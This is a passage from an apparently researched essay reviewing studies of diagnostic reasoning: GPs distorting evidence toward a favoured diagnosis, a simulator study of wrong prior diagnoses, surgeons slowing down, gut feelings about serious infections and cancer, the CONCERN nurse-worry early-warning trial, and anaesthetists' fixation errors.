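A control group of 36 doctors rated the same cues in random order, as if each came from a different patient. They could not form a favourite diagnosis, so their average rating served as the unbiased value of each cue. Distortion was the difference between a GP's rating and this average, and it was positive if the GP's rating leaned towards their current favourite. For example, if the control group's average for a cue was in the middle of the scale, a GP who favoured heart failure and rated the cue 2 points towards heart failure would have a distortion of 2.

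On a scale that ran 10 points either side of the middle, GPs with more than ten years in practice distorted cues by an average of 1.04 points, and less experienced GPs by 1.78. The more strongly GPs believed in a diagnosis, the more they distorted the next cue in its favour. Experienced GPs seemed to believe less strongly in their first diagnosis, which may be why they distorted less.

A fact can mean something different in the context of a case, so a GP whose rating differs from the control group's is not always wrong. Steering some GPs towards heart failure and others towards lung disease helps with this problem. If a fact really did favour heart failure in context, it would have raised the measured distortion of GPs who favoured heart failure but lowered it for those who favoured lung disease.

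The opposing cues in the third case were the same three facts that had steered the other half of the GPs, so by the end everyone had read the same balanced set of facts. On those facts, the two diagnoses were about equally likely. Yet 56% of the GPs who had accepted the steer still favoured the diagnosis it suggested, and the odds of doing so were about 40% higher for each extra point of distortion.

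Only 6% of all the GPs ended up in the middle of the scale, which was the balanced answer, while about 45% favoured the diagnosis that the last three cues supported. Contrary evidence changed many GPs' minds, but it mostly led them to favour another diagnosis instead of leaving them unsure.

### How small distortions add up

An average distortion of 1 or 2 points is small on such a long scale, but it matters because it is repeated, as an invented example illustrates.

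A doctor thinks a patient has a 60% chance of heart failure and a 40% chance of lung disease, so the odds on heart failure are 1.5 to 1. Five test results then arrive, each equally likely with either disease, so the odds shouldn't change. But the doctor reads each result as favouring heart failure by 1.3 to 1, and multiplies the odds by 1.3 each time. After all five, the odds are 1.5 × 1.3⁵, or about 5.6 to 1, which is a probability of about 85%.

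| Neutral results so far | Correct belief in heart failure | The doctor's belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 60% | 66% |
| 2 | 60% | 72% |
| 3 | 60% | 77% |
| 4 | 60% | 81% |
| 5 | 60% | 85% |

The doctor would find it hard to spot the mistake in any one step, because a result that favours a disease by 1.3 to 1 raises an undecided doctor's confidence in that disease only from 50% to 57%.

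Suppose the sixth result truly favours lung disease by 2 to 1. The correct belief in heart failure drops from 60% to 43%, so lung disease should be the leading diagnosis. But the doctor reads the result as favouring lung disease by only 2/1.3, or about 1.5 to 1, so their belief in heart failure drops from 85% to 78%. The doctor feels some doubt, but far too little. It would take four such results, instead of one, to bring their belief in heart failure just below 50%.

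The figure of 1.3 is an illustration, because ratings on a scale don't translate directly into odds. Keeping it constant may also understate the doctor's error. In the experiment by Kostopoulou and colleagues, each extra point of belief in a diagnosis was associated with about 0.3 points more distortion on the next cue, so distortion that strengthens a belief can lead to more distortion.

Confidence gained in this way is no evidence that the diagnosis is right. Suppose the doctor sees 100 such patients, of whom 60 have heart failure and 40 have lung disease. The neutral results raise the doctor's confidence in heart failure by 25 percentage points for all 100, but the diagnosis is still right for only 60. This could be one reason why having a lot of information tends to raise doctors' confidence more than their accuracy.

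### Strengthening the favourite or weakening its rival

When doctors rate evidence on a single scale that runs from one diagnosis to the other, researchers can't tell whether the doctors exaggerate the evidence for the diagnosis they favour or dismiss the evidence for its rival. *What You Find Depends on How You Measure It* (Nurek and Kostopoulou, 2016) explains that researchers therefore began to use two scales, one for each diagnosis.

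In two follow-up experiments, new groups of GPs saw the same three cases but rated support for their favourite diagnosis and for its rival on separate scales. In one, 96 GPs rated the cues' support for their favourite only 0.2 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10 than a control group did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they rated support for the rival 0.9 points lower. In the other, 85 GPs acted as their own control group by rating the same cues out of context a month earlier or later, and the results were almost the same.

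People choosing between consumer goods, such as backpacks or apartments, tend to both strengthen the favourite and weaken the rival. Doctors may differ because they learn to diagnose by ruling diseases out, so they look for reasons to dismiss the less likely disease. Not all GPs fitted the average, though. In the first follow-up, 31 of the 96 mainly weakened the rival, 17 mainly strengthened the favourite, and the rest showed no clear difference.

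Doctors may find it harder to notice when they underrate the evidence for a rival diagnosis than when they exaggerate the evidence for the one they favour. A doctor who suspects heart failure could ask whether they are reading too much into a finding, honestly answer no, and still misjudge which diagnosis it supports because they overlook how well it also fits lung disease.

Rating the rival separately may have prompted GPs to consider it. After the opposing cues, 34% of GPs in the two follow-ups still favoured the diagnosis the steer suggested, compared with 49% of all the GPs who used the single scale. The experiments involved different doctors at different times, so the scales may not be the only reason for the difference.

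Nurek and Kostopoulou tested the effect of the scales by asking 50 GPs to think aloud over the phone while they worked through two of the cases. Half used the single scale and half used separate ones. The two groups were equally likely to say that a neutral cue supported their favourite, but they differed in how often they said that it didn't support the rival. The way researchers ask about a diagnosis can therefore change how doctors think about it, so it is hard to tell how much doctors dismiss the rival when researchers aren't asking about it.

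### When new information suggests something else

Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues (2022), in *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*, let GPs type in their own diagnoses instead of choosing between two. In their first experiment, 194 GPs in England read about one patient with chest pain and another with breathlessness. After a short description of each patient, they gave a diagnosis and rated their certainty from 0 to 10. They then read more about the patient, including physical examination results. This information fit the diagnosis that the description suggested, but it could also suggest others. The GPs then rated their certainty in their first diagnosis again and gave a final diagnosis.

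Each GP also saw a list of possible diagnoses for one of the two patients. The list did not significantly affect GPs' certainty or how often they changed their diagnosis, so the results here combine cases with and without the list.

Average certainty in the first diagnosis fell by 0.85 points, from about 5.8 to 4.9, and GPs changed their diagnosis 48% of the time. This is good evidence that doctors' doubt can grow while they work on a case. However, the 48% includes cases in which GPs kept their first diagnosis and added another possibility, so they abandoned the first diagnosis less often than that.

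GPs who were more certain at the start were less likely to change their diagnosis, with the odds about a fifth lower for each extra point of certainty. Some of this resistance is reasonable. Evidence that favours the alternatives by 2 to 1 should lower a doctor's confidence from 60% to 43%, but from 90% to only 82%. Resistance is a problem when the early certainty was unjustified.

Kourtidis and colleagues also report that certainty fell less when it started higher. But their estimate for this is −0.149, and negative values in the rest of that analysis indicate a larger fall. Read the same way, the estimate would mean that certainty fell more when it started higher. The finding that GPs who were certain kept their diagnosis is better supported, because it recurred in all three of the paper's experiments.

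### When doctors choose what to look at

In their second experiment, Kourtidis and colleagues let 248 GPs request more information about two patients, one with chest pain and one with constipation. Each case had two versions, one suggesting a benign condition (muscular chest pain or irritable bowel syndrome) and the other a serious one (angina or bowel cancer). After giving a first diagnosis, the GPs could request up to seven items, such as the patient's family history or previous episodes of pain. The items were the same in both versions and were little help with the diagnosis. After each one, the GPs rated how much it supported their diagnosis and chose whether to continue.

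They requested about four items on average and changed their diagnosis only 17% of the time. Their certainty rose by about 0.4 points on average, but it rose by 1.24 points when the first diagnosis was benign and fell by 0.41 points when it was serious.

How differently GPs interpreted the same items depended on the case. Without a list of suggestions, GPs who first diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome rated the items 7.3 out of 10 for support on average, while those who first diagnosed bowel cancer rated them 3.2. In the chest pain case, the averages were 6.3 for GPs who first diagnosed muscular pain and 4.9 for those who first diagnosed angina.

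Distortion may be part of the reason, but the items were probably less neutral than the researchers intended. They included a normal heart tracing, which makes angina a little less likely, and the absence of blood in the stool, which does the same for bowel cancer. A GP who then became less sure of cancer was responding sensibly. Kourtidis and colleagues accept that GPs may have found more support for the benign conditions because these are more common and familiar.

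The rise in certainty about benign diagnoses matters because a mistaken one can leave a dangerous disease untreated. *Information search and information distortion in the diagnosis of an ambiguous presentation* notes that chest pain in primary care usually has a cause that isn't life-threatening, yet missed heart attacks are the most common reason for negligence claims against primary care doctors in the US. A GP who leans towards a benign explanation will usually be right, and each unremarkable finding will seem to confirm that explanation.

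The GPs also requested about 8% fewer items of evidence for each extra point of initial certainty, and rated the support from those items about half a point higher. A doctor who starts out too sure may therefore have fewer chances to find contrary evidence, and may give it less weight when it appears.

Doctors lost certainty when someone else selected the evidence and gained it when they chose for themselves, but who selected the evidence may not be the reason. The second experiment also had different patients and stronger early clues, and its new information was neutral instead of pointing to other diagnoses. Any of these changes could explain the different result.

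In *The Role of Predecisional Information Distortion in Misdiagnosis*, Nurek, Kostopoulou and Vadillo (2016) investigated whether distortion could lead to harm. They gave 148 family physicians one of two cases in which the patient might have either a common, benign condition or a rare, serious one. The evidence couldn't rule out the serious disease, so the right decision was to refer the patient to a specialist. The doctors made a first choice from a brief description. They then revealed further findings, rated how strongly each one supported each diagnosis, and updated their choice.

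Doctors who first chose the benign condition tended to settle on it. In a statistical analysis, this link was explained entirely by distortion, the doctors' tendency to read the findings in favour of their first choice. Of those who settled on the benign diagnosis, 70% didn't refer the patient, compared with 3% of those who settled on the serious one.

The two groups had looked at similar numbers of findings, but doctors who settled on the benign condition interpreted the findings differently. This departs from the usual picture of premature closure, in which doctors simply stop looking. An observer who checked only whether a doctor was still gathering evidence would have missed the problem. The analysis can't prove that distortion caused the final diagnosis, though, because a doctor with good reasons to think the illness benign would also rate the findings that way.

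### A wrong diagnosis from another doctor

Written cases give the doctor the evidence, but a real patient may not mention an important symptom unless asked. Felix Meyer, Filipovic and colleagues used a simulator to study what doctors ask when someone else has already given them a diagnosis (*Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis*, 2021).

Each participant played a resident on call in an emergency department. The patient was a mannequin with a pulse and visible breathing, voiced by an experienced doctor elsewhere. A nurse was there to help but had been told not to influence the assessment. The simulated patient was having a heart attack. When the participant asked why he had come, he said he had phoned his family doctor about sudden chest pain and breathlessness, and the doctor had told him to go to hospital urgently.

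The versions differed only in the reason the family doctor had given. Some participants heard that it was a medical emergency, some that it was a heart attack, and some that it was a pulmonary embolism. From then on, the patient gave scripted answers to questions and offered nothing unprompted. After four minutes, a senior doctor interrupted and asked for the likely diagnosis. Participants who had heard the wrong diagnosis got an extra minute to question it.

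| Diagnosis the patient reported | Students who recognised the heart attack | Physicians who recognised the heart attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48 of 52 (92%) | 20 of 21 (95%) |
| Heart attack | 49 of 52 (94%) | not tested |
| Pulmonary embolism | 14 of 52 (27%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |

Nearly all the participants could recognise a heart attack when nobody had suggested another diagnosis. When someone had, 31 of the 52 students (60%) and 6 of the 23 physicians (26%) gave pulmonary embolism as their final answer. The other two physicians who missed the heart attack named something else. The paper's abstract gives the physicians' share as 19%, which doesn't match the count of 6 out of 23.

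The participants didn't test the suggested diagnosis very hard. Students who heard the wrong diagnosis typically asked one question specific to pulmonary embolism, and physicians asked three. Those who reached the right diagnosis had asked no more of these questions than those who didn't. Among the physicians, the only question clearly linked with getting the diagnosis right was whether the pain spread to other parts of the body, which is typical of a heart attack. Among the students, asking what the pain felt like also helped.

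Lack of knowledge can't explain all the errors. The researchers had asked the students beforehand to list the typical symptoms of a heart attack, and those who listed spreading pain were no more likely than the others to ask the patient about it. The wrong diagnosis seems to have kept them from using what they knew. The physicians resisted the suggestion better than the students, though, so training or experience probably offers some protection.

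Doubt can also fail to grow because a doctor never sees the evidence against the diagnosis. The GPs who misread neutral cues had seen them, but participants in the simulator saw the strongest evidence against pulmonary embolism only if they asked about it. Those who never asked had much less reason to feel that anything was wrong.

Routine testing, which can catch an error the doctor doesn't suspect, was a better safeguard than doubt. Six of the eight physicians with a wrong diagnosis had ordered a full heart tracing, compared with only 14 of the 38 students with a wrong diagnosis. The tracing would probably have revealed the heart attack before the patient came to harm.

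Felix Meyer and colleagues stopped the physicians' trial early because a planned check found a large enough difference, and trials that end this way tend to exaggerate effects. They also didn't ask the physicians how sure they were, so some who said "pulmonary embolism" may have been quite unsure. Trusting a colleague's diagnosis is also often reasonable.

### Who changes their mind

Changing a diagnosis isn't always an improvement. In *Swapping Horses Midstream*, Eva, Link and colleagues (2010) showed 256 practising physicians a simulated patient with possible coronary heart disease. The physicians gave their first impression halfway through and a final diagnosis at the end. They were more likely to change their minds if they were less experienced, if their first impression was something other than heart disease, or if they hadn't asked about the patient's history of heart problems.

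According to a summary of the study on ALiEM, an emergency medicine education website, 66% of the more experienced physicians had correctly named heart disease halfway through, compared with 55% of the less experienced. Experience seems to have helped physicians keep a correct diagnosis more than it helped them change a wrong one. Both groups were about equally likely to move from a wrong first impression to heart disease, but the less experienced physicians were more likely to abandon that diagnosis after reaching it.

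In this experiment, physicians who started with the wrong diagnosis were more likely to change it than those who started with the right one, as we would expect if experts sense when their reasoning is going wrong. But how certain they were at the halfway point didn't predict whether they would change their diagnosis. The later evidence may have persuaded them even if they hadn't sensed earlier that something was wrong.

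This seems to conflict with the experiments by Kourtidis and colleagues, in which GPs who were less certain changed more often. But Eva and colleagues counted only a new leading diagnosis as a change, while Kourtidis and colleagues also counted additions to a list of possible diagnoses. Low certainty may lead doctors to add alternatives more often than it leads them to drop their leading diagnosis, although neither team tested this.

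In *Avoiding premature closure and reaching diagnostic accuracy*, Krupat, Wormwood and colleagues (2017) designed cases in which doctors needed to reconsider their initial diagnoses. The 75 participants were 25 medical students, 25 residents and 25 faculty internists. They received each of four complex cases in rounds. The first four rounds pointed towards a narrowing set of diagnoses, and from the fifth round on, new information conflicted with the earlier information.

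Participants who were more willing to switch diagnoses, asked for more rounds and kept more possibilities on their list were more accurate. Faculty internists were not significantly more accurate than students, despite knowing more medicine. With only 25 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference, but it gives no sign that long experience makes doctors good at noticing when the evidence no longer supports their diagnosis.

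Willingness to switch diagnoses helped in Krupat's cases because the early evidence was misleading, but it often hurt in Eva's case because many physicians had started with the right answer. Advice to keep an open mind doesn't help doctors work out which kind of case they have.

### Deciding what counts as a failure

In the laboratory tasks where people accumulated doubt well, they knew after each trial whether they had failed. A doctor has to decide whether a finding counts as a failure, and the diagnosis they favour influences that decision. If an unexpected result seems to fit that diagnosis well enough, the doctor doesn't count it as a failure, so even a perfect ability to add up failures wouldn't increase their doubt.

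This would explain why certainty fell after information that suggested other illnesses, but mostly rose after findings that fitted almost any diagnosis. It may also help explain why GPs lost certainty in serious diagnoses. Doctors expect particular findings with bowel cancer and angina, and a GP can notice when these are missing. They have fewer firm expectations for irritable bowel syndrome, so a test result can't contradict it as easily. If this is right, doctors should find it hardest to doubt diagnoses that are compatible with almost any finding, though no experiment here tested that directly.

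### What short tasks leave out

The online cases took GPs an average of 10 to 16 minutes, and the simulated emergency lasted four or five minutes. None of these experiments let doctors treat the patient and see what happened. Doctors might respond more strongly to a failed treatment than to a neutral line in a written case, although the team treating the woman with tuberculosis kept its diagnosis for days.

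We also learn little about very confident doctors from short tasks. In the experiments by Kourtidis and colleagues, average certainty began at only about 6 out of 10, perhaps because GPs were unwilling to commit themselves after a few sentences. The researchers suggest that asking GPs to rate their certainty may have kept the changes small, since people may be reluctant to change a number they have just given. They also point out that GPs who know they are in a study may think more carefully than usual.

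Most importantly, few of these experiments can show whether doubt grows more in doctors who are wrong than in doctors who are right. Kostopoulou and colleagues' balanced case had no correct answer, and the simulator trial had a correct answer but didn't record confidence. Krupat and colleagues came closest. They used cases with known diagnoses, included contrary evidence and measured certainty, but they don't list certainty among the factors linked with accuracy. A stronger test would record confidence at every step of a long case with a known diagnosis, and compare doctors who started out right with those who started out wrong.

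## Surgeons who slow down, gut feelings and nurses' worry

In written cases and simulations, no real patient suffers if the doctor is wrong. Experts may be better at sensing trouble in their own workplace, with a real patient in front of them. Studies of surgeons, GPs and nurses at work give this idea some support, and they are the strongest evidence that experts sense when their reasoning is going wrong.

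### Surgeons who slow down

An experienced surgeon carries out much of an operation automatically. In *Slowing down to Stay out of Trouble in the Operating Room*, Moulton, Regehr and colleagues (2010) studied the moments when surgeons stop working automatically and start to concentrate. The researchers call this "slowing down when you should", though the phrase refers to attention rather than speed. They held hour-long interviews with 28 surgeons from various specialties at four teaching hospitals. They also watched five surgeons who operate on the liver, pancreas and bile ducts, for a total of 147 hours across 29 operations.

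The researchers found four forms of slowing down, ranging from stopping the operation to what they call "fine-tuning", in which the surgeon carries on while attending to a minor problem. They conclude that automatic work can still be attentive, so a surgeon can notice that something has changed without deliberating.

*Slowing Down When You Should*, a companion paper on the same interviews, divides the triggers into two kinds. Surgeons plan some slowdowns before the operation, because a step is always risky (such as tying the blood vessels at the top of the thyroid gland) or because a scan has shown something unusual in this patient. Other slowdowns are responses to a surprise, such as a tumour stuck to the tissue around it. Only the responses to surprises are evidence that surgeons sense trouble, because a surgeon who always slows down at the thyroid vessels would do so even if nothing felt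 wrong.

Surgeons also failed to slow down when they should have, which Moulton and colleagues call "drifting", and this led to errors or near misses. HealthLeaders, a news outlet for hospital managers, quotes one surgeon in the study, whose team had been chatting during a routine operation, as saying that "bile duct injuries always happen in easy gall bladders". It also reports that the researchers observed that an error is often the only sign of drifting. If so, surgeons who drift often get no inner warning. The surgeons said that tiredness and confidence affected whether they slowed down.

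These studies show that surgeons recognise the experience and that observers can see it happen, but not how reliable it is. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* notes that the researchers chose surgeons with a reputation for excellent judgment and didn't compare their results with anyone else's. We also don't know how often the surgeons should have slowed down but didn't, because a lapse that does no harm is hard to detect.

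Experts who reliably sense danger should tend to sense it at the same moments. St-Martin, who worked in Moulton's research group, tested this by showing the same videos of gall bladder removals to ten surgeons who had each done more than 250 of these operations. As the surgeons thought aloud, some moments worried most of them, but the main finding was that they differed considerably in when they became concerned. Either some surgeons missed real dangers or others worried about harmless events, unless, as St-Martin suggests, there is no single standard of good judgment. The surgeons couldn't touch the tissue or control the operation, which may have added to the variation.

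### Gut feelings about sick children

To test how accurate gut feelings are, researchers need doctors to record them before the diagnosis is known. *Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children* (Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues, 2012) analysed 3,890 children in Flanders who saw a GP or community paediatrician with an illness that had lasted no more than five days. At the end of each consultation, before any test results, the doctor recorded two judgments. The "clinical impression" was whether the history, observation and examination suggested a serious illness. The "gut feeling" was whether something seemed wrong, even if the doctor didn't know why.

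Twenty-one of the children were later admitted to hospital with a serious infection, most often pneumonia. The table counts doctors who were unsure about their gut feeling as having one.

| | Serious infection | No serious infection |
|---|---|---|
| Gut feeling | 13 | 107 |
| No gut feeling | 8 | 3,762 |

Doctors had a gut feeling for 62% of the seriously ill children (the sensitivity) and no gut feeling for 97% of the others (the specificity). Seriously ill children were therefore 22 times as likely as the others to give the doctor a gut feeling, which is a high likelihood ratio for any medical sign. But serious infections were so rare that most gut feelings were still false alarms. A child's risk was about 1 in 185 overall, and about 1 in 9 if the doctor had a gut feeling.

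The result most relevant to the assumption comes from the 3,369 children whose illness the doctor had judged not to be serious. That judgment was wrong for six children. The doctor had a gut feeling that contradicted the judgment for two of those six and for 44 of the other 3,363. The likelihood ratio was 25.5, but with only six seriously ill children, the plausible range runs from about 8 to 82.

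In these cases, doctors' feelings disagreed with their own explicit assessment, which is close to sensing one's own mistake. The gut feeling detected wrong assessments with an AUROC of about 0.66, similar to the 0.64 for faculty internists' confidence in Friedman's study. It rarely raised a false alarm, but it missed four of the six errors.

The study also gives the working diagnoses for nine seriously ill children whom doctors didn't refer to hospital at the first visit. Seven of these diagnoses were wrong. One doctor, for example, diagnosed an asthma attack in a child with pneumonia. In four of the seven cases, the doctor felt that something was wrong but still didn't refer the child. Nine children are too few for firm conclusions, but these cases suggest that some doctors had a useful warning and didn't act on it.

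Some of the warning came from parents. When the clinical impression was reassuring, the odds of a gut feeling were 36 times higher if the parents said the illness was unlike any their child had had before. Convulsions, weight loss and a child who didn't laugh also made a gut feeling more likely. A doctor who feels uneasy because a mother does is using good evidence, but has not detected a flaw in their own reasoning.

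More experienced doctors' gut feelings weren't more accurate. With each extra year since qualifying, doctors were about 5% less likely to have a gut feeling that went against a reassuring assessment. Van den Bruel and colleagues think experienced doctors have fewer of these feelings because they learn to include the signs behind them in their conscious assessment.

Other studies of children are less encouraging. *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling* followed a large group of children with coughs and other respiratory infections. Doctors who had a gut feeling were much more likely to prescribe antibiotics or refer the child the same day. But after adjusting for other differences between the children, the researchers found no strong evidence that a gut feeling predicted which children would get worse in the next 30 days. The adjustment removes the part of the feeling that reflects recorded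 symptoms, so the result suggests that the feeling added little to what the doctor had already recorded. The antibiotics and referrals may also have prevented some of the bad outcomes that the feeling would have predicted.

### Gut feelings about cancer

GPs also have gut feelings about cancer, which develops much more slowly than an infection. *Understanding the role of GPs' gut feelings in diagnosing cancer* (Friedemann Smith, Drew and colleagues, 2020) combined the results of four studies. The odds of a cancer diagnosis were 4.2 times as high when the GP had recorded a gut feeling (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 7.9).

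The results of the four studies varied considerably, mostly because of a Danish one in which GPs had already referred all the patients for investigation. Without it, the odds were 5.4 times higher and the variation disappeared. The review lists each study's patient numbers, so we can add up the other three and compare them with the study of children.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Likelihood ratio | Share of gut feelings that were right |
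|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious infection in children, all cases | 62% | 97% | 22 | 11% |
| Serious infection in children, after a reassuring assessment | 33% | 99% | 25.5 | 4% |
| Cancer, three studies combined | 54% | 83% | 3.1 | 5% |

GPs' gut feelings about cancer were much less selective. GPs had such a feeling about roughly 18% of patients, compared with 3% of the children in Flanders, and still missed nearly half of the cancers. The cancer figures are rough because the three studies included different kinds of patients and didn't all ask the same question.

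They may also overstate how well gut feelings predict cancer. In the Norwegian study, GPs investigated 89.5% of the patients they had a gut feeling about and 30.6% of the rest. Doctors find more cancer in the patients they investigate, so some of the rest may have had a cancer that nobody found before the study ended.

Friedemann Smith and colleagues report that these feelings often began as a sense that the patient was unwell, without any suspicion of cancer. GPs who knew a patient well noticed changes in weight, skin colour or behaviour. Some then went back over the patient's story or looked beyond the most likely explanation, which is what a skilled person should do if the assumption is right. Others didn't pursue the feeling. Some left it out of their referral letters, and some had referrals rejected by specialists who wanted firmer evidence.

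Experience may help more with cancer than with children's infections. When GPs in a Dutch study referred patients because of a gut feeling, 43% of those referred by GPs with more than 15 years' experience had cancer, compared with 26% of those referred by less experienced GPs. But the experienced GPs may have waited for a stronger feeling before referring anyone, which would raise the percentage even if they were no better at telling who had cancer.

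### Nurses' worry

Nurses spend more time with hospital patients than doctors do, so they have more chances to notice small changes. Kahneman and Klein describe research on nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive. At first they couldn't explain how they knew. Researchers questioned them about specific incidents and identified a range of signs, some of which weren't yet in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

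On ordinary wards, the clues include paler skin, slight confusion, and blood pressure that takes longer to recover after a nurse turns the patient. Concerned nurses tend to check the patient more often and write more in the record. But colleagues rarely look at these notes, according to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors*, even though there is evidence that a nurse's concern is reason enough to act.

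The CONCERN system uses a machine-learning model to infer nurses' worry from what they record, when and how often, including observations beyond those that hospital policy requires. Its developers trained the model on hospital stays from 2015 to 2019 to predict whether a patient would deteriorate in the next 24 hours, and it achieved an average AUROC of about 0.95. The system shows a green, yellow or red symbol next to the patient's name in the electronic record and updates it every hour.

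Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, tested whether showing this symbol helps patients. They randomly assigned 74 units in four hospitals in the north-eastern United States either to show the symbol to nurses and doctors or to continue as usual. Each hospital took part for a year. The analysis covered 60,893 hospital stays and excluded patients receiving palliative care or with a do-not-resuscitate order. (The final version appeared in Nature Medicine in April 2025, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*.)

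| Outcome | Units with CONCERN, compared with usual care |
|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 35.6% lower risk |
| Sepsis | 7.5% lower risk |
| Unplanned transfer to intensive care | 24.9% higher risk |
| Average length of stay | 6.6 days instead of 7.2 |
| Cardiac arrest; readmission within 30 days | no significant difference |

The researchers describe the shorter stay as an 11.2% reduction, but their own averages and their adjusted ratio both give about 8.6%.

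The rise in transfers is probably part of how the system worked, because patients who reach intensive care earlier have a better chance of recovery. But it also makes the result for deaths harder to interpret. The analysis followed each patient only until the first serious event, so it didn't count deaths after an unplanned transfer to intensive care. More transfers could therefore lower the number of deaths counted even if just as many patients died.

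This is unlikely to explain the whole effect. The adjusted figures imply roughly 100 extra transfers and 100 fewer deaths in the CONCERN units, so it could explain the whole effect only if nearly all of the extra patients died after their transfer. But the true reduction in deaths could be smaller than 35.6%.

The trial is the best evidence in medicine that acting on a professional's sense of trouble can save lives. Like the exam candidates who spent longer on questions they got wrong, the nurses showed their concern through their actions, without anyone asking how sure they were. Nurses in the other units presumably worried too, so the benefit probably came from CONCERN showing the nurses' worry to the whole team.

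The nurses' worry was also about the patient. A nurse who checks someone's breathing every half hour can worry without having a diagnosis in mind, let alone doubting it. If the doctors have made a mistake, the nurse's worry may help them find it, but it would then help correct the doctors' reasoning rather than the nurse's own.

### Anaesthetists who stuck to one explanation

Even a worried doctor may not question the diagnosis. Jenny Rudolph studied anaesthetists in situations where the danger was obvious but its cause was not. Her thesis, *Into the big muddy and out again* (2003), is about fixation error, which means sticking to one diagnosis despite growing signs that it is wrong.

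*Modeling the Dynamics of Time-pressured Diagnostic Sensemaking* (Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll, 2007) describes a simulation in which 39 advanced trainees in anaesthesia each took over the care of a 29-year-old woman who urgently needed her appendix removed. The patient was a computer-controlled mannequin in a fully equipped operating theatre. It was difficult to get air into her lungs, and her oxygen level was slowly falling. There was evidence against every plausible explanation except the correct one, that mucus had partly blocked her breathing tube. Treatments for anything else brought no lasting improvement.

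Rudolph sorted the trainees' behaviour into four patterns.

| Pattern | Diagnoses | Treatments and tests |
|---|---|---|
| Stalled | Couldn't form a plausible one | Did little, and so learned little |
| Fixated | Chose one quickly, glanced at one or two others, then returned to it | Mostly repeated a single treatment |
| Vagabonding | Considered many | Rarely took more than one step to test any of them |
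| Adaptive | Considered one or more, and moved on when treatment failed | Worked through the standard steps for each |

The adaptive approach let trainees rule out wrong explanations and deal with the blocked tube. The fixated trainees found their diagnosis more plausible as they went on, even though the patient wasn't recovering and they had every reason to be alarmed about her. Rudolph concluded that failures in these crises came from limits in reflection, communication and metacognition, not from a lack of technical knowledge.

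The vagabonding trainees show that doubt isn't enough either. They were willing to consider other diagnoses but did too little to find out which one was right. *The dynamics of action-oriented problem solving*, a later paper on the same 39 trainees, argues that some confirmation bias helps, because a doctor needs to believe in a diagnosis for long enough to test it properly. A doctor learns much more from a treatment's failure after trying it thoroughly.

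Morrison and colleagues also built computer models of the process. In an early version, described in *Dynamics of Action-oriented Problem Solving* (2009), the fixated and adaptive doctors differed only in their confidence in a new diagnosis, which was 0.75 for the fixated doctor and 0.5 for the adaptive one. The vagabonding doctor's confidence was also 0.5, but this doctor was much slower to treat and test. The researchers chose these values to reproduce behaviour they had already seen, so the model can't prove that overconfidence caused the fixation. It does show how a modest difference in initial confidence could be enough to determine whether a doctor recovers from a wrong diagnosis.

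In the 2007 model, timing also matters. Up to a certain point, a doctor who is pursuing the wrong diagnosis can still correct it through a new idea or a more careful reading of the evidence. After that point, the doctor is too committed to the existing diagnosis for either to work.

These were trainees, so fully qualified anaesthetists might do better, and they all faced the same scenario. Rudolph also derived the four patterns from the same sessions the patterns describe. A stronger test would use the patterns to predict who solves a different problem.

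### When intuition deserves trust

Intuition can be impressive in some studies and useless in others. Kahneman and Klein's two conditions for trusting it help to explain why. The environment must be predictable, and people must have had a chance to learn its regularities, which takes long practice with quick, clear feedback.

Under these conditions, people can learn cues they can't describe, as the neonatal nurses did. Infection has early signs, and blood tests soon showed the nurses whether they had been right. Both conditions also hold for some problems surgeons face, such as sudden bleeding.

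GPs who suspect cancer get slower feedback, and it can mislead them. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century doctor who often predicted which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He examined their tongues without washing his hands in between, so he gave them the disease he had predicted. A GP who mainly investigates patients who give them a gut feeling that something is wrong faces a milder version of this problem. Most of the cancers the GP finds will be in those patients, so the feeling will seem more accurate than it is.

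The same person can therefore have good intuitions about one task and poor ones about another, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. They note that physicians and nurses appeared on both a list of professions with real expertise and a list of professions without it, because they did well at some tasks and badly at others.

In the study of children in Flanders, doctors' gut feelings were informative even though serious infections were so rare that most of the doctors must have had little practice at recognising them. This seems at first to contradict the account above. Van den Bruel and colleagues suggest that it happens because gut feelings depend mostly on knowing what is normal. A GP sees a great many children with ordinary viruses and learns how they look and behave. A child who doesn't fit this pattern stands out, even if the GP has never seen that child's disease.

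This works much less well for one's own reasoning. An ill child usually looks different from a healthy one, but a wrong diagnosis can feel just like a right one. Doctors also often lack the feedback that might teach them to tell right diagnoses from wrong ones.

Kahneman and Klein make the same distinction. Experts who recognise an anomaly are detecting a break in a pattern in the outside world. People are much worse at telling their own correct intuitions from faulty ones, because intuitions that come from real skill feel the same as those that don't. Confidence often depends on how well the information fits together, and weak, repetitive evidence can fit together very well.

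They allow for exceptions. Weather forecasters and engineers, who work with standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error, seem to know the limits of their expertise and often refuse to judge matters outside it. But knowing that a question is outside one's field is easier than noticing a mistake on a question within it.

### What the alarm responds to

Most of the evidence that experts sense trouble therefore shows them sensing that something is wrong with the patient, not with their own diagnosis. Surgeons responded to a stuck tumour, GPs to a child who didn't laugh, and nurses to a change in skin colour. In the clearest exception, doctors felt uneasy about their own reassuring assessments of a small group of children, but that unease came largely from the parents and the children's appearance.

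This kind of alarm can still expose faulty reasoning, but only indirectly. The mistake first has to produce something visible that doesn't fit, and the expert has to notice it and then attribute it to the diagnosis rather than the dose, the equipment or bad luck. The fixated trainees could hardly have missed that their patient was in danger, but they didn't attribute the danger to their diagnosis.

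The assumption is more plausible for errors that quickly cause visible trouble. A surgeon who cuts the wrong vessel will usually see blood within seconds. But the man with the brain tumour felt better on steroids, so a doctor relying on a sense of alarm about him would have felt reassured.

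## Trials of methods for making doctors reconsider

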